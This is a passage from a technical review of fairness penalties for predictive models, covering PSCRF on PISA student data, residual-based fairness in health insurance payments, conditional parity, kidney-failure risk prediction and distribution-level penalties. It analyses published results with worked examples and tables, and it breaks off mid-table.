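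Two further loss terms help separate the sensitive and diagnostic representations. One trains the diagnostic representation to predict five home conditions: books, tablets, an internet connection, a computer for school work and e-book readers. The other trains the sensitive representation to predict family status and the diagnostic one to predict an artificial, "counterfactual" status.

The penalty on averages is

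std(disadvantaged, general, advantaged) for the debiased representation − std(disadvantaged, general, advantaged) for the sensitive one,

where each group name stands for that group's average prediction. Training lowers the spread in the final predictions and raises it in predictions from the sensitive representation, so that the sensitive representation takes up as much of the group difference as possible. The penalty has a weight of 1, the same as the prediction loss.

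The paper leaves unclear whether the penalty is a variance or a standard deviation. It says that "std" represents the variance in this formula, but uses the same symbol for the standard deviation in its fairness measures. With a weight of 1 and scores between 0 and 1, the choice would matter a great deal. In the simple case above, a variance penalty would halve the spread and a standard-deviation penalty would remove it. PSCRF cut the gap between wealthy and poor students to 37% of its original size with NCD and 53% with KaNCD. These results look more like the effect of a variance penalty, but they can't establish which was used because PSCRF trains on a different loss and has several other terms.

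PSCRF also needs each student's family status to make a prediction, because its first two steps use family status as an input. It therefore lacks one of the main advantages of training with a penalty.

### What the penalty did

Zhang and colleagues tested PSCRF on the 8,485 Australian students and on 5,777 Brazilian students from the same PISA round, using family status (ESCS) and father's education as sensitive attributes. They built it on four base models. Item response theory (IRT) describes each student by one ability number, and its multidimensional version (MIRT) uses several. The other two models are NCD and KaNCD, which extends NCD to concepts that few exercises cover.

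Their main fairness measure is the standard deviation of the three groups' hit rates on correct answers. The clearest evidence about the penalty comes from removing parts of PSCRF, which they did for the Australian data, with IRT as the base model and ESCS as the attribute:

| Version | Spread of hit rates | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain IRT | 0.0338 | 0.7979 | 0.7266 |
| IRT with ESCS as an input | 0.0604 | 0.8080 | 0.7322 |
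| PSCRF without the penalty | 0.0609 | 0.8092 | 0.7337 |
| PSCRF with the penalty but neither supporting term | 0.0088 | 0.8016 | 0.7250 |
| PSCRF without the sensitive half of the penalty | 0.0132 | 0.8021 | 0.7257 |
| Full PSCRF | 0.0051 | 0.8022 | 0.7249 |

Adding the penalty to the rest of PSCRF cut the spread of hit rates by 92%, but lowered AUC by 0.0070 and accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. These losses are small relative to the reduction in spread, but a comparison with plain IRT does not show them. Full PSCRF has a higher AUC than plain IRT because it also uses family status and home conditions, which plain IRT lacks. Without the penalty, these additions and the larger network raised AUC by 0.0113, and the penalty then removed more than half of that gain.

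The table also suggests that the penalty accounts for nearly all of the reduction in spread. Without it, the causal components left the groups' hit rates further apart than plain IRT did, and about as far apart as IRT with ESCS added. With the penalty but neither supporting term, the spread was 0.0088, and adding both terms lowered it only to 0.0051. Removing the half of the penalty that acts on the sensitive representation more than doubled the spread, with almost no change in AUC.

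Zhang and colleagues then varied the weight of each loss term in turn. Raising the penalty's weight improved fairness rapidly and lowered accuracy slightly. Raising the weight of the prediction loss had the opposite effect, and fairness became unstable.

Results for all four base models follow, with the plain model's figure first and PSCRF's second:

| Attribute and base model | Australia, hit-rate spread | Australia, AUC | Brazil, hit-rate spread | Brazil, AUC |
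|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESCS, IRT | 0.0338 → 0.0051 | 0.7979 → 0.8022 | 0.0582 → 0.0162 | 0.7794 → 0.7893 |
| ESCS, MIRT | 0.0575 → 0.0098 | 0.8027 → 0.7983 | 0.0913 → 0.0279 | 0.7836 → 0.7804 |
| ESCS, NCD | 0.0425 → 0.0029 | 0.7868 → 0.7997 | 0.0669 → 0.0030 | 0.7675 → 0.7788 |
| ESCS, KaNCD | 0.0464 → 0.0110 | 0.8017 → 0.8045 | 0.0742 → 0.0363 | 0.7793 → 0.7892 |
| Father's education, IRT | 0.0293 → 0.0162 | 0.7979 → 0.8034 | 0.0366 → 0.0021 | 0.7794 → 0.7911 |
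| Father's education, MIRT | 0.0437 → 0.0194 | 0.8027 → 0.8073 | 0.0572 → 0.0247 | 0.7836 → 0.7827 |
| Father's education, NCD | 0.0313 → 0.0227 | 0.7868 → 0.8003 | 0.0428 → 0.0280 | 0.7675 → 0.7879 |
| Father's education, KaNCD | 0.0370 → 0.0114 | 0.8017 → 0.8066 | 0.0433 → 0.0340 | 0.7793 → 0.7930 |

The spread fell in all 16 cases. The reductions were generally smaller for father's education, which started from smaller differences in most cases. AUC rose in 13 cases and fell in three, all with MIRT. Since PSCRF differs from the plain models in its inputs as well as its penalty, these changes don't isolate the penalty's effect on AUC. The base model with the sensitive attribute as an input is a fairer comparison. When the attribute is ESCS, PSCRF has a lower AUC than that model for IRT, MIRT and KaNCD in both countries, but a higher one for NCD (0.7997 against 0.7911 in Australia and 0.7788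 against 0.7718 in Brazil). The added network may have made up for weaknesses in NCD, but the paper doesn't report results for NCD-based PSCRF without the penalty, which would show whether it did.

Zhang and colleagues also compared PSCRF with two other fairness methods. One adds the spread of hit rates directly to the training loss, and the other uses adversarial training to try to remove the sensitive attribute from the student profile. For ESCS, PSCRF had the smallest spread in every case. For father's education, the direct penalty on hit rates had a smaller spread than PSCRF with IRT in Australia and KaNCD in Brazil, and the two methods had equal spreads when used with MIRT in Australia. For ESCS with MIRT, both alternatives had a higher AUC than PSCRF in both countries, although Zhang and colleagues write that all the other debiasing methods predict less well. The paper gives one result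 per method and setting, with no margins of error. An alternative with a different penalty weight might have come closer to PSCRF, so the results don't establish which method has the best fairness-accuracy frontier.

### What happened to the averages

Hit rates are not what the penalty acts on. The group averages show its direct effect, and Zhang and colleagues report them for NCD and KaNCD on the Australian data. The first three columns below show how far each group's average score was above or below its recorded share of correct answers, in percentage points:

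| | Poor | Middle | Wealthy | Mean gap, wealthy minus poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCD | +4.04 | +4.13 | +3.55 | 16.49 |
| NCD with PSCRF | +8.09 | +3.50 | −2.79 | 6.10 |
| KaNCD | +0.42 | +1.41 | +2.09 | 18.65 |
| KaNCD with PSCRF | +5.50 | +1.33 | −1.63 | 9.85 |

With NCD, the poor group's average predicted score rose from 51.40% to 55.45%, although these students got only 47.36% of their answers right, so the average overestimate doubled from about 4 points to about 8. With KaNCD, the average went from almost exactly right to 5.5 points too high.

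PSCRF's penalty compares family groups, and it did not narrow the gap between the average predictions for Australia and Brazil. Zhang and colleagues cite this gap as another sign of unfair prediction, because KaNCD's average scores for the two countries are 26.3 points apart while the recorded rates are only 16.3 points apart. With PSCRF, the average scores were still 26.5 points apart.

Hit rates can also be equal when averages are not. With NCD as the base, the three hit rates were almost identical (a spread of 0.0029), while the average scores of wealthy and poor students were still 6.1 points apart. Making the averages equal would probably have raised the hit rate for poor students above that for wealthy ones. Something similar happened with IRT when the sensitive half of the penalty was missing, and the hit rate was 3.2 points higher for poor students than for wealthy ones. So the weight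 that gives the best score on the paper's fairness measure need not be the one that brings the averages closest together.

A second fairness measure in the paper is the share of correct answers that the model misses among disadvantaged students, minus the same share among advantaged students. It ignores the middle group. For NCD-based PSCRF on the Australian data, with father's education as the attribute, this difference is only 1.2 points, but the middle group's hit rate is more than four points from both of the others. This follows from the standard deviation of the three hit rates, which is 0.0227. By the pairwise identity, the squared gaps between the groups must add up to 9 × 0.0227², and the gap between the outer groups accounts for little of that total.

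The third measure, the "identified rate", is meant to reflect how well a model finds top students in the disadvantaged group. It is an F2-score, which combines precision (the share of predicted correct answers that are correct) with the hit rate and gives the hit rate more weight. But it is calculated from answers rather than students, and it rewards overestimation. A useless model that always predicted a correct answer would have a hit rate of 1 for poor Australian students and a precision of about 0.47, the recorded share correct. Its identified rate would be about 0.82, while no model in the paper's ESCS comparison for Australia exceeds 0.76. PSCRF raised the measure from 0.7183 to 0.7538 with NCD, but raising all poor students' predicted scores can produce such a gain without the model getting any better at finding top students.

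PSCRF does improve the paper's "degree of agreement", which measures how well the estimated mastery of concepts matches the order of students' results on exercises about them. With NCD on the Australian data, PSCRF raised it from 0.6248 to 0.7040, while adding ESCS as a plain input raised it only to 0.6384. The separate representations may therefore improve the diagnosis itself, even though they contribute little to closing the gaps.

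### Later work on fairness in student models

More recent research has mostly moved away from penalties on average scores. *Trustworthy Intelligent Education* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, groups PSCRF with methods that remove bias by causal reasoning, separately from those that add a fairness term to training. But tests that removed parts of PSCRF found that its fairness gains came almost entirely from such a term.

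The survey's examples of fairness-aware training rely on other ideas. FairCD, the method from *Understanding and improving fairness in cognitive diagnosis*, splits a student's proficiency into a biased and an unbiased component and trains the two to be unrelated. FairWISA, by Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Personalized Learner Modeling Without Sensitive Attributes*, doesn't use students' group labels, so it avoids collecting the family data that PSCRF requires for every student. According to Yu and colleagues, it infers stand-in groups by searching for the division of students under which the model is least fair, then retrains the model to remove that unfairness. But the inferred groups need not match poor and wealthy students, so closing the gaps between them doesn't guarantee closer averages for the groups a school or regulator cares about.

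Some unfairness in models of students comes from a lack of data and is unrelated to family background. Many students have answered only a few exercises, which can make their diagnoses both inaccurate and unfair. *Towards Accurate and Fair Cognitive Diagnosis via Monotonic Data Augmentation* addresses this by adding artificial training data.

*Selective Mixup for Debiasing Question Selection in Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2025), which shares four authors with PSCRF, examined tests that choose each question based on earlier answers. It grouped test-takers by the share of questions they answered correctly: up to 40%, 40 to 60%, and above 60%. In the paper's data, the trained question selector exaggerated existing differences. Among strong test-takers, the typical share of correct answers rose from around 60% in the data used to guide training towards 100% in the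 questions the selector chose. Among weak test-takers, it fell towards zero. As a result, the system overestimated strong test-takers and underestimated weak ones.

A penalty on group averages would make no sense here, because the groups are defined by how well they perform, and equal averages would erase what the test is meant to measure. Tian and colleagues instead gave the question selector more examples of untypical answers, such as correct answers from weak test-takers. They created these examples by blending each untypical answer with one from a similar test-taker in the middle group. On two benchmark datasets, this improved question selection on data outside the training set.

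*Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) audited several deep knowledge-tracing models, which track a student's mastery over time. On data from the learning platform Eedi, every model ranked answers less accurately for economically disadvantaged students. The gap, measured by ABROCA, was between 0.018 and 0.023. ABROCA is the area between two groups' ROC curves, the same curves used to calculate AUC. Where reweighting the data or adversarial training preserved accuracy, it left ABROCA essentially unchanged. Adversarial training had also done poorly in the PISA experiments, where it increased the spread of hit rates in four of the eight cases for ESCS.

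A penalty on averages would not necessarily do better on this test. Each group's ROC curve depends only on the order of scores within that group, so shifting all of a group's scores by the same amount does not change ABROCA. A model can give poor and wealthy students equal average scores and still be worse at predicting which questions a poor student will get right.

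## Equal average predictions and equal average errors

Mean parity compares groups' average scores without using their recorded outcomes. A competing criterion requires the model's average error to be the same for each group. This error is the group's mean residual, its average recorded outcome minus its average score. A positive mean residual means that the model underestimates the group's outcomes on average.

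### The residual identity

Let ȳ₁ and ȳ₀ be the average recorded outcomes of the two groups. The gap in mean residuals is

(ȳ₁ − m₁) − (ȳ₀ − m₀) = (ȳ₁ − ȳ₀) − (m₁ − m₀),

which is the outcome gap minus the mean gap. If the group means are equal, the gap in mean residuals is the whole outcome gap. If the mean residuals are equal, the mean gap must match the outcome gap. So unless the groups' average outcomes are equal, no model can meet both demands, however accurate it is.

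The averages that Zhang and colleagues report for the PISA data show this on real models, in percentage points:

| Comparison and model | Outcome gap | Mean gap | Gap in mean residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthy minus poor, NCD | 16.98 | 16.49 | 0.49 |
| Wealthy minus poor, NCD with PSCRF | 16.98 | 6.10 | 10.88 |
| Wealthy minus poor, KaNCD | 16.98 | 18.65 | −1.67 |
| Wealthy minus poor, KaNCD with PSCRF | 16.98 | 9.85 | 7.13 |
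| Australia minus Brazil, KaNCD | 16.28 | 26.25 | −9.97 |

With NCD, PSCRF reduced the gap in mean predictions by 10.39 points and increased the gap in mean residuals by the same amount. KaNCD had exaggerated the difference between wealthy and poor students, so the first 1.67 points of narrowing made its average errors more equal, and the next 7.13 points made them unequal in the other direction. Narrowing KaNCD's predicted gap between Australia and Brazil would make both its average predictions and its average errors more equal until the gap reached 16.28 points.

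Two groups can have equal mean residuals even when the average prediction for each group is wrong. NCD's mean residuals are almost the same for wealthy and poor students only because it overestimates both groups by similar amounts.

### Balancing residuals in a linear model

Calders and colleagues offered a constraint on residuals as the alternative to equal means. In a linear model the mean gap is vᵀβ, so with an outcome gap of d, equal mean residuals require vᵀβ = d instead of vᵀβ = 0. The best-fitting solution has the same form as before, with a different target:

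β = β̂ + ((d − Δ̂) / k) · S⁻¹v.

In the earlier example with past answers and books at home, ordinary least squares gave coefficients of 10 and 2 and a gap of 7.8 points between the groups' mean predictions. If the recorded gap is 9 points, balancing the residuals raises the coefficients to about 10.6 and 2.9, whereas equalising the mean predictions lowered them to 6 and −4.

Ordinary least squares leaves the residuals uncorrelated with every input. If group membership is an input, the residuals therefore have the same mean in both groups without any constraint. The constraint matters when group membership is not an input.

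### Paying for mental health care

In several US health insurance markets, insurers receive payments that depend on how sick their members are. These payments are based on a regression that predicts each member's spending from age, sex and diagnoses. If it predicts too little for some group, insurers lose money on those members and can deter them from enrolling by covering fewer of the drugs and services they need. Zink and Rose (2019) tried to correct this underprediction for people with mental health and substance use disorders in *Fair Regression for Health Care Spending*.

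They used records from 2015 to predict the 2016 spending of 100,000 privately insured people, 13.8% of whom had such a disorder. Spending averaged $11,520 a year for people with a disorder and $5,880 for everyone else. Ordinary least squares underpredicted spending for people with a disorder by an average of $1,872 each.

If both groups had the same mean prediction, $6,651 (the average for the whole sample), the shortfall for people with these disorders would grow to $4,869, 2.6 times its current size. Insurers would have an even stronger reason to avoid them. Zink and Rose write that enforcing similar predictions "would be unfair to both" groups, and they define fairness by residuals instead.

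They compared several ways of doing this on held-out data. R² is the share of the variation in spending that the formula explains:

| Method | R² | Underpayment, people with these disorders | Overpayment, everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 12.9% | $1,872 | $293 |
| Squared penalty on the gap in mean residuals | 12.8% | $1,208 | $188 |
| Penalty on the group's mean underpayment | 12.5% | $232 | $34 |
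| Constraint that the group's mean prediction equals its mean spending | 12.4% | $46 | $4 |

The constraint removed 98% of the underpayment and lowered R² by half a percentage point. The squared penalty, which comes from Calders and colleagues, looks weak mainly because its weight was too low. At a weight of 30,000, it cut the gap in mean residuals from $2,165 to $1,396. Reducing the gap to $50 would take a weight of roughly 2.3 million, according to the shrinkage formula for squared penalties.

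The penalty on mean underpayment has a different weakness. It uses the signed value, not its square or absolute value, so the objective keeps falling as payments for the group rise past the correct level. Zink and Rose got good results with a weight of 10,000, but at 30,000 the formula greatly overpaid for the group and R² fell to 9%.

Even the successful constraint probably leaves insurers underpaid for many members whose disorders the payment formula doesn't recognise. The formula's diagnosis categories would have identified only 2.6% of the sample as having one of these disorders, against 13.8% under the broader definition. The regression therefore had to raise payments through a few recognised conditions, with the largest relative increase, 180%, for schizophrenia.

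Balancing residuals can also greatly reduce accuracy. In simulations with samples of 1,000 people, the constraint reduced R² from 10.4% to −8.8% in one scenario and from 56.0% to −33.5% in another. A negative R² means that predicting the overall average for everybody would have been more accurate. Group membership in these simulations depended on a combination of two inputs that a linear model could not reproduce, so correcting the average for a group that made up 6% of the population probably required large changes to everyone's scores. Adding a variable for the group would avoid this, but Zink and Rose note that such a variable may be unavailable, or may encourage doctors to provide too much or too little care.

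### Course recommendations

In *Beyond Parity*, Yao and Huang (2017) penalised both kinds of gap on the same data. They studied recommender systems, which predict how much a user will like an item. Their "non-parity" is the absolute gap between two groups' average predicted ratings. Their "value unfairness" is the absolute gap between the groups' mean residuals on each item, averaged over the items, so overestimating women's interest in one course can't cancel out underestimating it in another.

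They simulated 400 students rating 300 courses. Women who enjoyed science and engineering made up 10% of the students and men who did made up 40%, and the groups also differed in which courses they tended to rate. On ratings the model had not seen, the results were:

| Penalty | Squared error | Value unfairness | Non-parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.317 | 0.649 | 0.362 |
| On non-parity | 0.324 | 0.697 | 0.251 |
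| On value unfairness | 0.130 | 0.245 | 0.324 |

Bringing the groups' average predictions closer together made the errors less equal. Penalising value unfairness made them more equal and cut the squared error by more than half, probably because it pushed the model to fit each group's average for each course when some groups had supplied few ratings. But on real film ratings from 2,953 people, the same penalty only reduced value unfairness from 0.234 to 0.223, and the error hardly changed. The large gain seems to depend on how unbalanced the simulated data were.

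### Removing only the unexplained part

Conditional parity is a middle position between equal average predictions and equal average errors. It allows the groups' average predictions to differ only as far as some accepted factor explains the difference, and requires equal average predictions among people who are alike on that factor.

Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, illustrate it with a fictitious university that has 1,000 applicants of each sex. Of these, 800 women and 200 men apply to medicine, and the rest apply to computer science. Medicine accepts 15% of women and 25% of men, and computer science accepts 35% of women and 45% of men. Overall, 41% of men and 19% of women get in, a gap of 22 percentage points.

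They find the explained part by calculating what the gap would be if each programme accepted men and women at the same rate, halfway between the two actual rates. Medicine would then accept 20% and computer science 40%. Men would still have a higher overall acceptance rate, 36% against 24%, because more of them apply to the easier programme. So 12 points of the gap are explained and the other 10 are not. Forcing the overall rates to be equal would mean favouring women within each programme, which the three researchers call reverse discrimination. The title of their later article, *Quantifying explainable discrimination and removing illegal discrimination in automated decision making* (2013), describes the part to be removed as illegal.

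The same split works for average scores. Let p₁(e) and p₀(e) be the shares of each group in category e, and m₁(e) and m₀(e) their mean scores there. Then

m₁ − m₀ = Σ [p₁(e) − p₀(e)] · [m₁(e) + m₀(e)] / 2 + Σ [m₁(e) − m₀(e)] · [p₁(e) + p₀(e)] / 2.

The explained part is the sum containing the differences in shares, and the unexplained part is the sum containing the differences in scores. A conditional penalty adds up the squared gaps within categories and does not penalize differences in shares.

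Using each programme's actual overall acceptance rate, 17% for medicine and 43% for computer science, instead of the halfway rate would make the explained part 15.6 points. But medicine's rate is low partly because most of its applicants are women, whom the university treats worse, so the explained part would then include some of the bias.

With several explanatory attributes, there may be too few people with each combination of their values to compare the groups. Calders and colleagues addressed this with propensity modelling. Usually, this means a model uses only the explanatory attributes to estimate how likely each person is to belong to group 1. People with similar probabilities are then placed in the same stratum. Within a stratum, the explanatory attributes have roughly the same distribution in both groups, so they can't account for much of any remaining gap.

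In US census data, women worked 36.4 hours a week on average and men 42.4, which explains part of the difference in their incomes. When Žliobaitė and colleagues adjusted the training data within categories of an explanatory attribute, the unexplained gap in predicted high incomes fell almost to zero in most cases, and accuracy dropped by at most 5%. But much of the gap also disappeared when they treated family relationship as the explanation, because its values include "husband" and "wife", which reveal gender. An attribute that stands in for group membership can explain nearly any gap. The researchers leave the choice of acceptable explanations to lawmakers and experts.

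### When the explanation is itself a disadvantage

The PISA data contain a harder case, because Zhang and colleagues accept learning conditions such as books, but not family wealth, as a basis for diagnosis. Suppose that 70% of wealthy students and 30% of poor students have many books at home. Suppose also that students with many books answer 65% of questions correctly and the others 45%, regardless of wealth. Wealthy students then average 59% and poor students 51%. The difference in books accounts for the whole eight-point gap, so conditional parity would leave it unchanged.

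But poor students have fewer books largely because their families are poor. Home possessions also count towards ESCS, so adjusting for them partly adjusts for the sensitive attribute itself, just as adjusting for "husband" and "wife" partly adjusts for gender. The OECD describes a fair education system as one where learning outcomes don't depend on family background, and by that standard the eight points are unfair whatever explains them.

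Even complete statistics could not settle which explanations to accept. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) argues that criteria based only on the joint distribution of predictions, group membership, other features and outcomes can't conclusively resolve questions of fairness. Children who have books might score higher because they learn from them, or because families with books also help their children in other ways. Even if books do teach children, it remains a moral question whether a child should lose a place at a selective school for not having them, as conditional parity would allow.

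PSCRF doesn't apply conditional parity, although the argument for PSCRF suggests that it should. It penalizes differences between groups' overall average predictions, including differences that come from books and computers.

### Averages among people with the outcome

Another option is to compare average scores only among people who turn out to have the outcome. Nakamoto, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease*, did this for patients at risk of kidney failure. Early treatment can delay the disease, so they considered missing a patient much more harmful than raising a false alarm.

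For each group g, their measure of unfairness is

U_g = mean score of white patients who developed kidney failure − mean score of patients in group g who did.

A perfect predictor would give all these patients a score of 1, so U_g would be zero even if kidney failure were more common in one group. In their data, kidney failure affected about 7% of Black, Hispanic non-white and Asian patients and 4% of white patients. Mean parity would have required equal average risk scores across groups despite this difference.

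Training adds Σ λ_g · n_g · U_g to the usual loss for predicted probabilities, where n_g is the size of group g. Nakamoto and colleagues implement this as ordinary training with a weight for each patient. Patients who did not develop kidney failure have a weight of 1. A patient in group g who developed kidney failure has a weight of 1 + λ_g · n_g / (number of cases in the group). With 7% of the group affected and λ_g = 0.05, this is about 1.7. If all three groups have that λ, the weight of a white patient with kidney failure falls to about 0.7. As with the penalty on mean underpayment, nothing in the formula stops the adjustment at equality, and a very large λ would drive the scores to opposite extremes.

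The method therefore needs well-chosen weights. It draws sets of λ values at random, trains a model with each and keeps the set whose model has the best combined score for accuracy and fairness on held-out data. This score counts a group's gap only if the group does worse than the reference group. It can weight the gaps by group size, weight all groups equally or use only the largest gap.

In simulations that gave accuracy and fairness equal importance, the method reduced the average gap by 8 points and accuracy by 3 points when all groups were of moderate size. When all groups were small, it reduced both by 7 points. When one group was small and the others were larger, choosing weights by the largest gap instead of by group size made that gap 7 points smaller and accuracy 4 points lower.

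The clinical test used US primary care records of 67,901 patients, 2,817 of whom developed kidney failure in 2019. Race and ethnicity were not inputs. The model flagged anyone with a predicted risk above 15%, and the gaps below are differences from white patients in the hit rate, here the share of kidney failure cases that the model flagged:

| Model | Accuracy | Overall hit rate | Gap, Black | Gap, Hispanic non-white | Gap, Asian |
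|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 95% | 38% | 6 points | 8 points | 15 points |
| Gaps weighted by group size | 95% | 39% | 0 | 0 | 10 points |
| Largest gap only, low fairness weight | 95% | 27% | 4 points | 1 point | 2 points |

Nakamoto and colleagues report an 85% reduction in the average gap with no appreciable loss of overall fit. They attribute this to weighting all groups equally in their text, but to weighting by group size in their results table. The 85% is itself an average weighted by group size, so Asian patients, who make up 2% of the sample, have little effect on it. Averaging the three groups equally gives a reduction of about 66%.

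The unchanged accuracy is weak evidence that the penalty was harmless, because a model that never predicted kidney failure would be right for 96% of these patients. The overall hit rate is more informative, and it rose slightly. But the baseline gaps are uncertain, because another table in the paper gives Black and white patients the same hit rate, 38%, without the penalty. The model that closed most of the gap for Asian patients, reducing it to 2 points, flagged only 27% of all cases, so it missed about 300 more patients than the model without a penalty.

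## What equal averages leave unequal

The penalty in the kidney study acted on patients' average scores, but in the clinic it mattered who scored above 15%. Two groups can have the same average score and very different shares of people above a cut-off.

### Parity in decisions and in scores

Statistical parity for decisions requires the same selection rate in every group. If s is the score and c the cut-off, then

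P(s > c | group 1) = P(s > c | group 0).

Statistical parity for scores requires equal shares of both groups to score above any given cut-off, which makes the distribution of scores the same in both groups. Groups with the same distribution have the same mean, so statistical parity implies mean parity, but not the reverse.

Suppose two groups both have normally distributed scores with a mean of 0.5, but the standard deviation is 0.1 in the narrow group and 0.2 in the wide group. Different cut-offs then select these shares:

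| Cut-off | Narrow group | Wide group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.6 | 15.9% | 30.9% |
| 0.7 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| 0.8 | 0.1% | 6.7% |

A cut-off of 0.7 is two standard deviations above the mean for the narrow group but only one for the wide group, so it selects seven times as large a share of the wide group. A cut-off of 0.3 selects a larger share of the narrow group.

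For scores between 0 and 1, a group's mean score equals its selection rate averaged over all cut-offs from 0 to 1. The gap between two groups' means is therefore their average gap in selection rates, and equal means only require those gaps to cancel out across cut-offs. In the example, the wide group's advantage at high cut-offs offsets its disadvantage at low ones. But a lender or employer usually applies one cut-off, and opposite gaps at other cut-offs don't help the people who fall below it.

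### Why training uses average scores

Even if selection rates are what matter, a direct penalty on the gap between them is poorly suited to gradient training. As with the 80% rule, a small change in a score usually alters no decision. As a function of any one score, the selection rate is flat on both sides of the cut-off and jumps at the cut-off itself. Its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so gradient training can't use it to determine which way to move the score.

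Researchers therefore replace the step with a function that has a slope. The simplest choice is the score itself, which turns the gap in selection rates into the mean gap. The covariance constraint of Zafar and colleagues replaces the step with the signed distance from the decision boundary. If a model outputs only 0 or 1, the mean gap equals the gap in selection rates, because the mean score is then the selection rate. The two gaps can differ when scores fall between 0 and 1.

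### When the stand-in fails

Lohaus and colleagues showed that a classifier can satisfy such a substitute perfectly and still select the groups at very different rates. They studied classifiers that select a person when a number f(x) is above zero, and methods that replace the yes-or-no decision with f(x). Adding a constant to every f(x) raises both group averages equally, so the substitute doesn't change, but who is above zero can. In the example with narrow and wide groups, raising every score by 0.2 while keeping the cut-off at 0.7 leaves the mean gap at zero but reduces the gap in selection rates from 13.6 points to zero.

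Their counterexample uses a small artificial dataset with two inputs, two groups and two outcomes. They trained a linear classifier with the substitute constraint, then shifted its decision boundary without changing the slope. The original and shifted classifiers scored the same on the substitute but had different gaps in selection rates.

Flexible models make the problem worse because they can change a few people's scores without affecting anyone else's. In a group of 100, adding 2 to the scores of five people the model already accepts raises the group average by 0.1 and changes no decisions. Lohaus and colleagues saw this pattern on Adult, a widely used set of US census records for predicting high incomes. Tightening the fairness limit had almost no effect on selection rates unless they also forced the model to stay simple.

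Substitutes closer to the step also have problems. One by Zafar and colleagues uses the smaller of f(x) and zero, which follows the true gap better but makes training non-convex, so it may not find the best solution. Wu, Zhang and Wu instead limit the gap with an upper and a lower bound. On the artificial dataset, no classifier could satisfy both bounds with equal tolerances of 1.13 or less, although a gap in selection rates cannot exceed 1.

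The remedy that Lohaus and colleagues propose, SearchFair, keeps an imperfect substitute but checks the real decisions. It minimises

L(f) + λ · R(f) + β · Ω(f),

where R is a convex approximation of the signed gap in selection rates and Ω discourages complicated models. Because R has a sign, a larger λ keeps pushing after the groups are equal and eventually favours the other group. Zink and Rose found this a nuisance in their payment formula, but SearchFair relies on it. Lohaus and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the true gap changes continuously as λ changes. So if one value of λ favours the first group and another favours the second, some value in between makes the selection rates equal. SearchFair looks for it by trying the midpoint, measuring the actual gap in decisions and keeping the half of the range that still contains the crossing. Ten rounds were enough in the experiments.

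They compared SearchFair with five alternatives on six datasets, repeating each experiment ten times. SearchFair always brought the gap on test data close to zero, and only a non-convex method by Cotter and colleagues did as well. The linear substitutes gave reasonable results with linear models on Adult and on Dutch census data, but usually much worse results with flexible models. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the substitutes achieved little with either kind of model.

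On the Dutch and CelebA data, SearchFair lost only a little accuracy. On Adult, every method that achieved parity came close to giving everyone the same prediction, so a classifier guaranteed to be fair can still be of little use. The comparison also somewhat disadvantaged the alternatives, because Lohaus and colleagues chose each model's other settings for accuracy alone. The alternatives tended to improve when they also considered fairness in choosing those settings.

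SearchFair equalises decisions at a single cut-off. An institution that later raises or lowers the cut-off may find the gap open again.

### Penalties on the whole distribution

Someone who doesn't know the cut-off in advance can compare the two distributions in full. The most direct measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the maximum gap between the groups' cumulative distributions. It compares the share of each group at or below every score t and takes the largest difference. This is the largest gap in selection rates that any cut-off could produce. For the narrow and wide groups it is 16 points, at cut-offs of about 0.36 and 0.64. On a finite sample the statistic changes in steps, so it has the same gradient problem as the selection rate and works better as a check than as a training penalty.

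The Wasserstein distance measures how far scores must move to turn one distribution into the other. To calculate it for two groups of equal size, one sorts the scores in each group, pairs the people with the same rank, and averages the squared differences within pairs. The square root of this average is the 2-Wasserstein distance, W. Since the average difference between paired scores is the mean gap,

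W² = (m₁ − m₀)² + the variance of the paired differences.

The first term is the ordinary squared penalty on the mean gap. The second is exactly what that penalty ignores.

Kernel mean discrepancy, usually called maximum mean discrepancy or MMD, compares scores through a similarity function, or kernel. A common choice is exp(−(a − b)²/(2h²)), which is 1 for identical scores and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth h sets how quickly it falls. Let A₁ be the average similarity of two people drawn from group 1, A₀ the same for group 0, and B the average similarity of two people from different groups. Then

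MMD² = A₁ + A₀ − 2B.

If the distributions are the same, people are as similar across groups as within them, and the result is zero. Replacing the kernel with the product a · b gives the squared mean gap, so the mean-gap penalty is a special case that depends only on averages.

The Cauchy–Schwarz divergence, which Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, turned into a fairness penalty, combines the same ingredients differently. For two score densities p and q it is

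D = −log [ (∫ p·q)² / (∫ p² · ∫ q²) ],

which is zero only when p and q are identical. Its estimate from a sample is log A₁ + log A₀ − 2 log B. Squeezing all scores towards a common value shrinks the mean gap and the Wasserstein distance, but it leaves this divergence unchanged, because only the relative overlap of the two densities counts. As with MMD, the estimate compares every pair of people in a training batch, so doubling the batch roughly quadruples the work.

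The measures react as follows to a difference in spread and to a difference in means:

| Measure | Means both 0.5, standard deviations 0.1 and 0.2 | Means 0.5 and 0.6, standard deviations both 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean gap | 0 | 0.10 |
| Maximum gap between cumulative distributions | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| 2-Wasserstein distance | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| MMD², with h = 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Cauchy–Schwarz divergence | 0.22 | 0.50 |

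The mean gap is the only measure that doesn't detect the difference in spread. The Wasserstein distance is the same for the difference in spread as for the shift in means, while the other three distribution measures are about twice as large for the shift.

Liu and colleagues compared their penalty with one on the mean gap, using a neural network and ten random splits of each dataset. COMPAS contains criminal records for predicting reoffending, and ACS-I contains newer US census data on income. The parity gap below is the difference between the groups' rates of positive predictions, in percentage points:

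| Data and attribute | Parity gap, no penalty | Parity gap, mean-gap penalty | Parity gap, Cauchy–Schwarz | Accuracy, mean-gap penalty | Accuracy, Cauchy–Schwarz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 16.52 | 1.29 | 2.42 | 82.42% | 83.31% |
| Adult, race | 13.47 | 2.45 | 2.16 | 83.64% | 83.53% |
| COMPAS, gender | 13.22 | 5.78 | 1.30 | 64.20% | 64.25% |
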